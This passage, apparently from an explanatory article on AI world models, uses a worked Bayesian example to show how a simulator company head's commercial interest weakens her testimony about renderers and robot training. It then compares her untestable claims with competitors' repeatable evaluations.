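Li's commercial interest makes her testimony weaker evidence, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that renderers are unfit to train robots. If a neutral expert would say so with a probability of 90 per cent if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, hearing it from that expert should raise the reader's estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. A seller of simulators might say it with a probability of 90 per cent if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false. The seller's statement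 should then raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, which is still above the reader's starting point.

Li's concessions deserve more trust because a company head gains little by classing her company's own RTFM as a renderer or by warning that generated geometry can contain intersecting surfaces. Independent tests are most needed for the claims that favour World Labs and come without measurements, such as those about the collapsing city and the untrainable robot.

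The same caution applies to her competitors, such as the Google DeepMind researchers who graded Veo 3's clips themselves and the Kling developers who helped create L3DE. But they describe what they tested and how, so other researchers can repeat much of their work, which isn't possible with Li's city.
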